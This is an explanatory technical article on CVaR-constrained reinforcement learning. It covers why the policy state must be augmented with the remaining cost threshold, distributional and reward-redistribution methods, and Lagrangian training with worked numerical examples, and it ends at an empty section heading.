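# State augmentation and distributional reinforcement learning for CVaR-constrained policy optimization

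## What does a limit on CVaR require that a limit on average cost does not?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or time spent speeding, within a set limit. Most methods apply that limit to the average over many runs, but the average can stay within the limit even when a few runs go very badly. Some researchers therefore limit conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead, a risk measure from finance that averages only the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. This changes both the information a policy needs while it acts and the quantities a learning algorithm has to estimate.

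### The constrained problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

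In the safety version, each step also has a nonnegative cost, separate from the reward. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use simulated robots. The cost is 1 for every step above a speed threshold or, in navigation tasks, the number of kinds of violation occurring at that step. The episode cost C is the plain sum of these costs. Their episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the cost limit d is 25.

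Giving a cost its own limit spares the designer the search for the right penalty to subtract from the reward. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason the approach has become standard practice. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) tried large penalties in a driving simulator, where the normal penalty for a collision was 50. With a larger penalty, such as 1,000, the learned drivers became so cautious that they often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

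With R for the return and π for the policy, the standard constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

Most algorithms attack it through the Lagrangian, which folds the limit into the objective:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d).$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ weights cost in the training objective. Training raises λ while the average cost exceeds the limit d and lowers it when the average is below d. With neural networks, this search may still produce a policy that misses the limit.

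Many of these algorithms have an actor-critic design. The actor is a network that represents the policy, and the critic is a second network that predicts the outcome of taking a given action in a given state. Training moves the actor towards actions with better predictions. Constrained versions such as SAC-Lagrangian (as described in *Generalizable Resource Scaling of 5G Slices using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) use one critic for reward and another for cost. Critics usually predict discounted sums, in which an amount k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. The limit applies to the undiscounted episode cost, so the critic predicts a different quantity from the one being limited, even when the limit is on average cost.

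### A policy that passes one test and fails the other

Tetteh and Fleming give an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but the worst 10% of episodes average 100, four times the limit.

The Lagrangian does not correct this, because it depends on cost only through the average. The average is 15 below the limit, so training lowers λ and puts less weight on cost than before. The limit on the average would also allow the worst episodes to average more than 100. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of at most d allows the worst α fraction of episodes to average as much as d/α, which is 250 for d = 25 and α = 0.1.

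### VaR, CVaR and the problem of ties

The u-quantile of the episode cost is the smallest value t for which at least a share u of episodes cost t or less. Value-at-risk is the quantile at which the worst α fraction begins:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf\{t : P(C \le t) \ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

CVaR averages all the quantiles from there upwards. Writing F⁻¹(u) for the u-quantile,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

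For 100 recorded episodes and α = 0.1, the CVaR estimate is the average of the ten highest costs. CVaR equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α shrinks towards 0. Readers from finance will know it as expected shortfall or average value-at-risk, two of the synonyms that *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) lists.

Throughout, α is the tail fraction, so α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Much of the literature uses α for the confidence level, so the same quantity has α = 0.9 and a factor of 1/(1 − α) instead of 1/α. In papers that apply CVaR to returns rather than costs, the bad tail is the low end.

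Many papers introduce CVaR more simply, as the average of all costs at or above VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but badly wrong for the example. Exactly 90% of the 100 episodes cost 0 or less, so VaR at α = 0.1 is 0. Every episode costs at least 0, so the simpler definition averages all of them and gives 10, the plain mean. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) showed in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that such definitions also lose a basic property of a sensible risk measure, that the risk of a sum should never exceed the sum of the risks. The integral avoids both problems by averaging over exactly the worst α of the probability.

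Computing CVaR sometimes means counting only part of an outcome's probability. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives an example with six equally likely losses and a tail fraction of 5/12. The two highest losses have a combined probability of 4/12, and half the probability of the third-highest makes up the remaining 1/12, so the weights in the average are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. This matters in safe reinforcement learning because episode costs are often counts of violations, and a good policy produces many episodes that cost exactly zero.

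### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Sorting episodes is fine for measuring a finished policy. For improving one it is awkward, since the boundary of the tail moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way round this by turning the boundary into a variable ν and minimising over it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\;\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

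Here (C − ν)₊ is the amount by which the episode cost exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. Their proof assumed continuous losses for simplicity, but the formula also holds when losses are tied.

In the example, for any ν between 0 and 100, the cost of one episode in ten exceeds ν by 100 − ν, so the expected excess is 0.1 × (100 − ν). Dividing by 0.1 gives 100 − ν, and adding ν gives 100. The expression is larger when ν is below 0 or above 100, so its minimum is 100, which matches the CVaR.

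Raising ν by a small step shows why the minimising ν is the VaR. The first term grows by the size of the step, and the second shrinks by the step times P(C > ν)/α. Their sum therefore falls while more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than ν, and rises once fewer do. The minimum lies where the share of episodes above ν crosses α, which is where the worst α fraction begins. If exactly a fraction α lies above every ν in a range, all those values minimise the sum, which explains the flat stretch from 0 to 100 in the example. Rockafellar and Uryasev define VaR as the left end of that range. With α = 0.05 instead, the only minimiser is 100. With α = 0.2, it is 0, and CVaR is 50.

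For a limit, the formula has a convenient consequence. Any ν at all, good or bad, gives a value at least as high as the true CVaR. So if the expression is at most d for some ν, the CVaR is at most d too, and if the CVaR meets the limit then ν = VaR will show it. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use this equivalence to write the CVaR-constrained problem with ν as one more thing to optimise. They minimise one discounted cost while limiting another; in terms of return and episode cost, their Lagrangian becomes

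$$\max_{\pi,\,\nu}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)_+\big]-d\Big).$$

For a fixed ν, everything in it is again an expectation. But the second expectation is now of a function of the total episode cost that has a kink at ν, instead of a sum of separate step costs.

### Other limits on the tail

A CVaR limit is one of three conditions that people might mean by a safe policy, and it is stricter than one of the others and looser than the other. The looser condition is a chance constraint, which is equivalent to a limit on VaR. It caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d but ignores by how much. Chow and colleagues consider VaR particularly useful where there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot's collision with an obstacle. The strictest condition is an every-episode constraint, which allows no episode's cost to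 exceed d.

Two policies show how the four conditions differ when d = 25 and α = 0.1. Policy A is the one from the example. Policy B has 90 episodes with a cost of 0, nine with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 100.

| Limit | Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | E[C] ≤ 25 | 10, passes | 1.9, passes |
| Chance (VaR) | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1 | 0.10, passes | 0.01, passes |
| CVaR | CVaR₀.₁ ≤ 25 | 100, fails | 19, passes |
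| Every episode | C ≤ 25 always | highest 100, fails | highest 100, fails |

Because neither the average nor the VaR can exceed the CVaR, a policy that meets a limit on CVaR also meets the same limit on the other two. The reverse is not true. Policy A could double the cost of its bad episodes to 200 and still meet the limits on the average and VaR. VaR does not depend on how large the worst costs are, which Sarykalin and colleagues consider both a weakness and a strength. It permits large risks, but VaR estimates are also statistically more stable, and CVaR may perform worse on new data if the model of the tail is poor. This concern applies to any method that has to learn the tail from samples.

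Tang and colleagues use "worst cases" to mean the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *WCSAC* (Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) likewise measures safety by CVaR at a chosen level. Neither method bounds the single worst episode unless α is close to 0. At α = 0.1, such an algorithm could meet its limit and still produce policy B, which has one episode at four times the limit.

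### Why whole-episode CVaR does not split into steps

The CVaR discussed so far, which papers call static CVaR, is that of the total episode cost, seen from the start. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show what is hard about it with a small decision problem. With their payoffs restated as costs (two minus the payoff), the episode ends at once with cost 0 with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the agent reaches a state where it must choose between a certain cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1.

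When CVaR is computed from the start of an episode with α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those that reach the choice. Their average cost is 2 with the certain option and 1.3 with the gamble, so the gamble is better. But if the agent applies α = 0.1 afresh when it reaches the choice, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes have a cost of 4, compared with 2 for the certain option, so the agent abandons its plan to gamble. Economists and control theorists call this time inconsistency.

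One way to make plans consistent is to use nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step to the CVaR of the next step. This gives a simple recursion, but the result is no longer the average cost over any fixed share of episodes. It can also lead to far more cautious plans. Gagne and Dayan extend their problem so that a cost of 7 lies at the end of four unlikely turns, each with probability 0.1, and the agent can avoid this risk at the start by accepting a certain cost of 6. Under nested CVaR at α = 0.1, each unlikely turn makes up the worst tenth of outcomes at its step and so counts as if it were certain. The agent therefore accepts the cost of 6 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of a cost of 7.

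This choice never arises with averages, because the average cost from any state is the cost of the next step plus the average, over possible next states, of the average cost from there. In the original problem, with the gamble, this gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13, which is correct. A critic can therefore store one number for each state and action. For the same reason, a policy that sees only the current state can maximise expected return, as Godbout and Durand (2025) recall in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*.

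The same calculation fails for whole-episode CVaR. At α = 0.1, the two possible next states have CVaRs of 0 and 4. Their average is 0.4 and their nested CVaR is 4, but the correct answer is 1.3. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) states that the property behind such recursions holds only for expectations and for measures of the maximum type, the two ends of the range of α. To get 1.3, the agent would have to use a tail fraction of 1 at the choice, because every episode that reaches it already belongs to the worst tenth. The state does not contain enough information to determine this fraction, which depends on how the episode got there and on how all the other episodes might have gone. The best policy for whole-episode CVaR may therefore have to depend on the history as well as the current state.

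## Why does the policy need to know the cost already incurred?

Suppose an episode has two steps. The first costs 0 or 8 with equal probability, whatever the agent does, and both outcomes lead to the same state. In that state, the agent chooses between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Let α be 0.5, so that CVaR is the average cost over the worse half of episodes.

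A policy that depends only on the current state must apply the same rule in every episode at the second step. If it always takes the sure cost, the totals are 4 and 12, and CVaR is 12. If it always gambles, the worse half consists of totals of 28 and 20, each with probability 0.05, and totals of 8 for the remaining 0.4, so CVaR is 11.2. Gambling with probability p gives 12 − 0.8p, which is no better than always gambling. A policy that also depends on the first cost can take the sure cost after 0 and gamble after 8. Half of its episodes then cost 4, and the other half cost 8 or 28 with an average of 10, so CVaR is 10. The agent can therefore meet a CVaR limit of 10 only if its policy depends on the first cost.

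The policy should gamble after a first cost of 8 and take the sure cost after a first cost of 0. An episode that has already cost 8 will be in the worse half whatever the policy does next, so only its average cost matters, and the gamble has the lower average, 2. After a first cost of 0, the sure cost keeps the episode out of the worse half, while the gamble would sometimes bring the total to 20.

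### Carrying the remaining threshold

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula produces this rule mechanically. Finding the lowest CVaR means minimising over both the policy and ν, and the order of the two minimisations makes no difference:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed ν, the inner problem is to minimise the expected overshoot, the amount by which the episode cost exceeds ν. Past costs affect the overshoot only through how much of ν is left. This remaining threshold, s, starts at ν and falls by each cost incurred.

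When ν = 8, a first cost of 0 leaves s = 8. The sure cost then causes no overshoot, while the gamble causes an overshoot of 12 with probability 0.1, or 1.2 on average, so the agent takes the sure cost. A first cost of 8 leaves s = 0, where the sure cost overshoots by 4 and the gamble by 2 on average, so the agent gambles. The expected overshoot across both cases is 1, and the formula gives 8 + 1/0.5 = 10.

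Other values of ν lead to other policies:

| ν | After a first cost of 0 | After a first cost of 8 | Value of the formula | CVaR of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gamble | gamble | 12 | 11.2 |
| 8 | sure cost | gamble | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | sure cost | sure cost | 12 | 12 |

Any ν from 4 to 8 gives 10, and no other value does as well.

When costs are discounted by γ per step, the threshold needs rescaling too. After a cost c, the agent has s − c left in the units of the current step, and a cost at the next step counts for only γ times as much. In the next step's units, the remaining threshold is

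$$s' = \frac{s-c}{\gamma}.$$

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, proved that for a fixed ν, policies that use the full history of states, actions and costs can do no better than policies that use only the current state and s. (In episodes of fixed length, the policy also needs to know how many steps remain.) They also showed that a best ν and a best policy exist if costs are nonnegative and bounded and some technical conditions hold. Without discounting, the accumulated cost would serve just as well as s, because once ν is fixed each determines the other. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* traces the general technique to at least 1977, when a paper on expected utility proposed a "summary space".

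Fixing ν also removes the time inconsistency in Gagne and Dayan's problem, where the best ν is 0. An agent that reaches the choice between the certain cost and the gamble has incurred no cost, so s is still 0 and the agent compares plain averages. The gamble has the lower average, so the agent keeps to its plan. Bäuerle and Ott make the general point that if the decision maker keeps ν fixed instead of α, the rest of the plan remains optimal for the updated threshold.

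Their result is for minimising CVaR. Maximising reward under a CVaR limit adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, but for fixed λ and ν the policy still needs the same two inputs.

### What the extra variable costs

The remaining threshold is continuous even when the environment has only a few states, so a method that stores values in a table has to round it. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) stored a rounded running cost and the current stage in the state, so the table needs a copy of each original state for every combination of the two. In a 1,000-step episode with a cost of 0 or 1 per step, as in Tetteh and Fleming's speed tasks, the running cost alone can take 1,001 values. Discounting widens the range the table must cover, because the remaining threshold can grow. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 8 grows to about 1,200 after 500 steps without cost.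 Methods that carry a risk level instead avoid this growth, because the risk level stays between 0 and 1.

The search over ν is a smaller burden, because s is an input to the policy and one round of training can cover every starting threshold. But the search must be global. In the two-step example, the best response for every ν between about 10.2 and 12 is to take the sure cost, and the formula's value is exactly 12 throughout that range. A method that adjusts ν by following the gradient could stop there and never find the policy that achieves 10.

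The third difficulty is that the learning signal comes late. In Bäuerle and Ott's augmented problem, individual steps have no cost, and only the overshoot at the end counts. A robot that speeds at step 10 of 1,000 gets no feedback until the episode ends, and then has to work out which of its actions caused any overshoot.

In problems without a fixed end, the lack of an immediate cost creates a mathematical defect. Dynamic programming finds values by repeatedly applying a Bellman operator, which replaces the estimate for each state with the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the operator is a contraction, each application brings any two estimates closer by at least a fixed factor, so the process converges to the same answer from any starting point. With no immediate cost to add, estimates that start at zero stay at zero. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in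 *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, proved that zero everywhere is the operator's only fixed point among bounded functions. The correct values are unbounded, since an agent whose threshold is already far below zero faces an overshoot at least that large. Bäuerle and Ott avoided this problem by admitting only functions of a particular shape, but Muni and colleagues note that it is unclear how to enforce that shape in a neural network or in Q-learning, the standard method for learning action values from experience.

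### Predicting the distribution of what is still to come

An agent that can predict the whole distribution of its future costs can calculate the expected overshoot at any step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this idea. The theory uses returns and adds a variable called stock to the state. Stock is an initial amount plus the rewards so far, rescaled by 1/γ at each step. If costs are negative rewards and the initial amount is ν, stock is the remaining threshold.

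For each combination of state, stock and action, the algorithm keeps a distribution of the future return G. It chooses the action with the highest expected value of min(stock + G, 0), which is the negative of the overshoot. It then updates the distribution using the step's reward and the distribution at the next state, so it can learn from every step before the final overshoot is known. The starting distributions can have almost any shape if their average magnitudes share a common bound. If episodes have a maximum length, the method is exact after that many rounds of updates. With discounting and no fixed end, the bound on the error is multiplied by the discount factor γ each round.

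For CVaR, the algorithm still needs a starting stock, and Ávila Pires and colleagues choose it by grid search. They prove that for any ε > 0, a grid with spacing ε and a policy obtainable by their method come within 4ε of the best possible CVaR. The policy must be accurate enough, however, which is harder to achieve when the tail fraction α is small. The formula divides the expected overshoot by α, so at α = 0.01 an error of 0.01 in the overshoot can become an error of 1 in CVaR. The theorem also does not specify how wide the grid must be, which depends on the problem.

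Their neural-network agent, DηN (pronounced "din"), adapts the deep Q-network, an agent for Atari games, to receive the stock as an extra input and predict quantiles of the return. They tested how it handles CVaR on a four-by-four grid with two main exits. The safe exit gave a reward of 1 and the risky one gave 3, but every route to the risky exit crossed a cell that gave a penalty of 2 half the time. They trained 30 agents independently and ran each for 200 episodes at every tail fraction tested. The same trained agent could be used for all the tail fractions by changing only the starting stock. At small tail fractions the agents went to the safe exit, and as the fraction grew they took the risky one more often.

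The agents changed their behaviour in the right direction, but this could improve CVaR only slightly. Before discounting, the risky exit returns 3 or 1, so its worse outcome equals the safe exit's return. The safe exit is better for a cautious agent only because of the slight discounting (γ = 0.997).

Some episodes also ended with a return of zero, a poor result at any tail fraction. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to errors in the predicted distributions. A badly chosen starting stock could make all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Meanwhile, repeated division by γ made its negative stock more negative, until no future reward could offset it.

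A harder test used the Atari game Pong. Agents had to match a requested discounted score, which tested the use of stock but not CVaR. For targets from −4 to 2, the average error was between 0.14 and 0.29 points, but for a target of 4, the agents averaged only 2.26. The researchers had to shorten episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because after 25 seconds discounting had reduced the effect of a point to about 0.32.

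The Pong results depended on a technique called stock editing, which replaces the starting stock in recorded play and recomputes the later stock values. This works because the game behaves the same whatever the agent's stock. One recording can therefore provide training examples for many thresholds.

### Charging for the overshoot as it happens

Muni and colleagues keep ordinary expected values and change the timing of the signal instead. They work with rewards, but their idea is easier to see with costs. At each step, the agent pays for the amount by which that step increases the overshoot:

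$$\text{charge} = (c-s)_+ - (-s)_+.$$

The charge is zero while enough of the threshold remains. The step that exhausts the threshold incurs a charge for the excess, and every later cost counts in full. The intermediate terms cancel, so the discounted charges sum to the final overshoot (C − ν)₊, minus a constant that is zero unless ν is negative, and the agent faces the same problem as before. In the two-step example with ν = 4, a first cost of 8 brings an immediate charge of 4.

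Ávila Pires and colleagues' theorem on reward design gives the same charge as a special case. Muni and colleagues show that the resulting Bellman operator is a contraction on all bounded functions and that its only fixed point is the correct value function, so an algorithm can start from a table of zeros. The values stay bounded because they exclude any overshoot that has already happened. Beyond a certain range, changing the threshold does not affect the value, so it is safe to clip s to a finite interval.

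The signal is denser than before, but it can still be zero for long periods. An episode whose cost stays below ν incurs no penalty, even if its cost comes close to ν.

For computation, Muni and colleagues round the threshold to a grid with spacing Δ. Rounding it down at every step gives a lower bound on the best achievable CVaR of the return, and rounding up gives an upper bound. The policy from the lower bound loses at most

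$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}.$$

This guarantee is weak for rare events. In their main experiment, γ was 0.9, the lowest possible return was −100, and 5,000 grid values covered the range from −110 to 110. With these settings, the guarantee allows an error of about 4 at α = 0.1 and about 40 at α = 0.01. The actual errors may be much smaller, and in their tests the two bounds approached the true value as the grid became finer.

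The experiment simulated a robot crossing a four-by-five grid. Each step had a penalty of 1, or 10 in a crater, and the robot moved in the intended direction 75% of the time. The experiment compared value iteration, which is given the transition probabilities, with Q-learning, which learns from experience. Q-learning used each observed move to update the values for every threshold, much like stock editing. The researchers ran both methods with ten random seeds, then simulated 10,000 episodes for each policy at tail fractions from 0.01 to 1.

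At small tail fractions, both methods achieved a better CVaR than the policy with the best average return, and the robot entered craters less often as α fell. The methods agreed closely except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route switches from a corridor to a longer, safer path. Q-learning had converged after 50,000 training iterations. All the problems were small enough for tabular methods, and Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to later work. They also optimised the discounted return, so a policy that scores well could still have a high undiscounted episode cost.

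The same charge also works without discounting if episodes have a fixed length. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, 2026) uses it to show that the best policy needs no randomness and depends on the past only through the accumulated cost. The paper also bounds how many sampled transitions an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy. The bound grows with the number of original states and actions, but is not multiplied by the number of possible accumulated costs. This fits the success of stock editing, because the agent already knows how the accumulated cost changes, so the extra variable adds computation but doesn't require separate experience for every value. Small tail fractions still require many samples, since putting the CVaR formula into the paper's general bound makes the required number grow as 1/α².

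Researchers have also used the remaining threshold where the rewards are uncertain. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers an agent that never observes numerical rewards. After each episode, a person says whether it was better or worse than a fixed reference episode, and an adversary may flip a limited number of these answers. The agent estimates the rewards, giving less weight to the comparisons it is most uncertain about, and subtracts the estimated rewards from its threshold as it acts. Ni and Lai proved a bound on regret, the total CVaR lost relative to the best policy, in which the penalty for corruption is proportional to the number of flips divided by α. They tested the method on a two-step problem with α = 0.2, 20 flipped answers and 6,000 episodes. When the agent knew the transition probabilities, average regret across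 four kinds of attack was 2,603 to 2,700 with the weighting and 5,367 to 5,505 without it. When it had to learn them, the ranges were 3,559 to 3,630 and 5,943 to 6,026. A simpler method that ignored corruption sometimes had even lower regret, but its confidence sets became unreliable, and with 80 flips they failed to contain the true reward parameters in every trial.

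## How is a policy trained to meet a CVaR limit with accumulated cost in the state?

When ν and λ are fixed and the state includes the remaining threshold, finding a policy is an ordinary decision problem. Training also has to find ν and λ, and Chow and colleagues adjust them together with the policy. Their Lagrangian from earlier, L, is the average return minus λ times the amount by which the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression exceeds d. The policy's adjustable parameters, such as neural network weights, are denoted θ.

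Training looks for a local saddle point, where no small change in θ and ν raises L and no change in λ lowers it.

### Three updates

The gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[R-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(C-\nu)_+\Big],$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\nu}=\lambda\Big(\frac{P(C\ge\nu)}{\alpha}-1\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\lambda}=d-\nu-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)_+\big].$$

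The algorithm updates θ and ν by gradient ascent and λ by gradient descent. ν rises when more than a fraction α of episodes have a total cost of at least ν and falls when fewer do, so it moves towards the VaR. The multiplier λ rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds d.

The policy gradient is harder to compute because the agent does not know how the environment responds to its actions. The simplest version runs a batch of episodes and gives each one a score, R − (λ/α)(C − ν)₊. It then multiplies each score by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken in that episode, and averages the results over the batch. Moving θ in the direction of this average makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The calculation does not need the environment's transition probabilities because they do not depend on θ.

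The earlier policy had 90 episodes that cost 0 and 10 that cost 100. With α = 0.1, d = 25 and ν = 50, the fraction of episodes that cost more than ν is exactly α, so ν doesn't change. The estimate of CVaR is 100, which is 75 over the limit, so λ rises. If the limit were on the average cost, which is 10, λ would fall. In the policy update, each episode that cost 100 has a penalty of 500λ, and the other 90 have none.

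Most episodes therefore contribute nothing to the cost part of the gradient, and the estimate is noisy when α is small. Chow and colleagues sampled 500,000 episodes in one experiment and a million in another. As future work, they suggest importance sampling, which over-samples the tail and corrects for the over-sampling.

As written, this version uses a policy that depends only on the current state. It can compute the correct gradient without the remaining threshold, but its policies lack the memory that the best policy may need. In the earlier two-step example, it could not bring CVaR below 11.2, although 10 is possible.

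### Adding the threshold to the state

The actor-critic versions put the remaining threshold s into the state and learn during the episode. As before, s starts at ν and becomes (s − c)/γ after a cost c. Ordinary steps keep their usual reward, and the end of the episode adds a cost of

$$\frac{\lambda\,(-s)_+}{\alpha}.$$

Discounting shrinks this final cost by exactly as much as rescaling s enlarged it, so the episode's total is the same score as before. An ordinary critic can learn to predict this total from the state and s by comparing its prediction at each step with the reward received plus its prediction at the next step. The difference guides the policy update.

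Chow and colleagues offer two ways to update ν. The first can run at every step and compares the critic's predictions for starting thresholds slightly above and slightly below ν. The second runs after the episode ends and checks whether the episode used up its threshold. With either method, λ can be updated only at the end of the episode, because the overshoot doesn't enter its estimate until then. The step-by-step penalty used by Muni and colleagues would give the same total earlier.

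The critic learns fastest, followed by ν, the policy and then λ. For instance, their step sizes at update k could be k^(−0.55), k^(−0.7), k^(−0.85) and 1/k, respectively. As training goes on, each variable's changes become negligible compared with those of the one before it. This lets the critic evaluate the current policy, ν approach the VaR, and the policy settle before λ changes much.

### What the convergence proof covers

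Chow and colleagues prove that the episode-based algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy with probability 1. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, action probabilities that vary smoothly with θ, and a maximum episode length that holds for every policy, which a time limit ensures. It also assumes that at least one policy has a CVaR strictly below the limit (strict feasibility), though a designer may not know in advance whether such a policy exists.

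The actor-critic proof needs two further assumptions that are harder to meet. First, the critic's error must vanish, but the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features and may be unable to represent the true values. Second, the training samples must come from a distribution that gives less weight to later steps, but an agent running its policy collects every step equally. Chow and colleagues leave a proof for samples collected this way to future work. Even if the assumptions hold, the result applies only to the policy that training converges to, so earlier policies may break the limit.

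### A purchase and an advertising campaign

The first experiment simulates a buyer who watches a fluctuating price for up to 20 steps and decides when to accept it. The objective and the limit use the same discounted cost, which may be at most 3 when averaged over the worst 5% of episodes. After training, each policy ran for 10,000 episodes.

| Method | Average cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
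| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, ν updated every step | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, ν updated every episode | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, VaR limit | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

All three methods with a CVaR limit of 3 kept the CVaR to about 2. This extra caution made the average cost of the policy-gradient version 70% higher. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima. At a saddle point, λ = 0 if the CVaR is below its limit, so such a policy would have to be a local optimum for the average cost alone.

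The last row shows that a policy can meet a VaR limit and still have a high CVaR. That policy's VaR is well below 3, but its CVaR is higher than that of the actor-critic policy trained with no limit.

The second experiment used an Adobe simulator of visitors to a large company's website. The agent chose among four classes of advertisement at each of 15 steps, and the return was the discounted number of clicks. The stated limit required an average return of at least 0.12 among the worst 5% of users. For the actor-critic method, adding the limit raised the reported CVaR of the return from 0 to 0.137 and cut the average return from 0.581 to 0.253. For the policy gradient method, it raised the CVaR from 0.037 to 0.126 and cut the average from 0.396 to 0.287.

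These numbers fit an average over the lowest 95% of users, with VaR as the level that only the top 5% exceed. They cannot describe the worst 5% of users, because the reported VaR for the limited actor-critic policy is 1.890, and if 95% of users had returns at least that high, the average would be about 1.8 or more. If the numbers cover the lowest 95%, training moved clicks from a few heavy clickers to everyone else, so the results give little evidence about rare bad outcomes.

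### Does the right multiplier exist?

Chow and colleagues cite Bäuerle and Ott for the claim that a CVaR-constrained problem has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the time, the state and the accumulated cost. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) point out that Bäuerle and Ott treat CVaR as the objective, with no separate reward to maximise, and say it may still be an open question whether the result extends to a limit on CVaR.

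For fixed ν and λ, the problem is ordinary and a deterministic policy is good enough, so that part of the extension is routine. It is uncertain whether a λ exists that leads to the best policy that meets the limit.

This can fail in a one-step problem where a safe action has no reward and no cost, and a risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 100. Let α = 0.1 and d = 25. If the policy takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward is 10p. Its CVaR is 1,000p until p reaches 0.1, and 100 for larger p. The best permitted policy therefore has p = 0.025 and an average reward of 0.25. Neither deterministic policy can match it, since always taking the safe action earns nothing and always taking the risky action breaks the limit. The best policy may therefore need randomness when CVaR is a limit, although it does not when CVaR is the objective.

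Now suppose the learner finds the best combination of p and ν for each λ. Below λ = 0.1, the best policy always takes the risky action, and above 0.1 it never does. At λ = 0.1, these two policies tie with a Lagrangian value of 2.5, while the right policy, p = 0.025, has a value of 0.25. So no multiplier makes the right policy optimal. The difference between 2.5 and the 0.25 achievable within the CVaR limit is called a duality gap.

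The gap arises because a small share of risky episodes can make up the whole tail. When a policy chooses at random between two others, its CVaR is at least the weighted average of theirs, and often much higher. This also affects Chow and colleagues' proposal to use spare room under the limit by combining the cautious policy with the risk-neutral one. They justify it by the convexity of CVaR, but that property applies to sums of costs, not random choices between policies. If the agent picks one of the two policies at the start of each episode, some mixture will still meet the limit exactly, but simple interpolation can give the wrong proportions. In the one-step problem, it suggests taking the risky action 25% of the time, when the correct share is 2.5%.

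Fixing ν closes the gap because it turns the CVaR limit into an ordinary limit on an average, the average overshoot. At ν = 0, for example, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression is 1,000p for every p, and λ = 0.01 makes all values of p equally good, including 0.025. The safe order is therefore to search over ν in an outer loop and find a multiplier for each ν. The update speeds of Chow and colleagues give the opposite order, since ν and the policy both converge for each value of λ.

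Their theorem guarantees only a local solution. A local saddle point exists here at p = 0.025, ν = 0 and λ = 0.01, but a local search can miss it. If p starts above 0.1, ν settles at 100 and no episode's cost exceeds it. The policy gradient then pushes the policy towards even more risk, whatever the value of λ.

### A duality result for CVaR over steps

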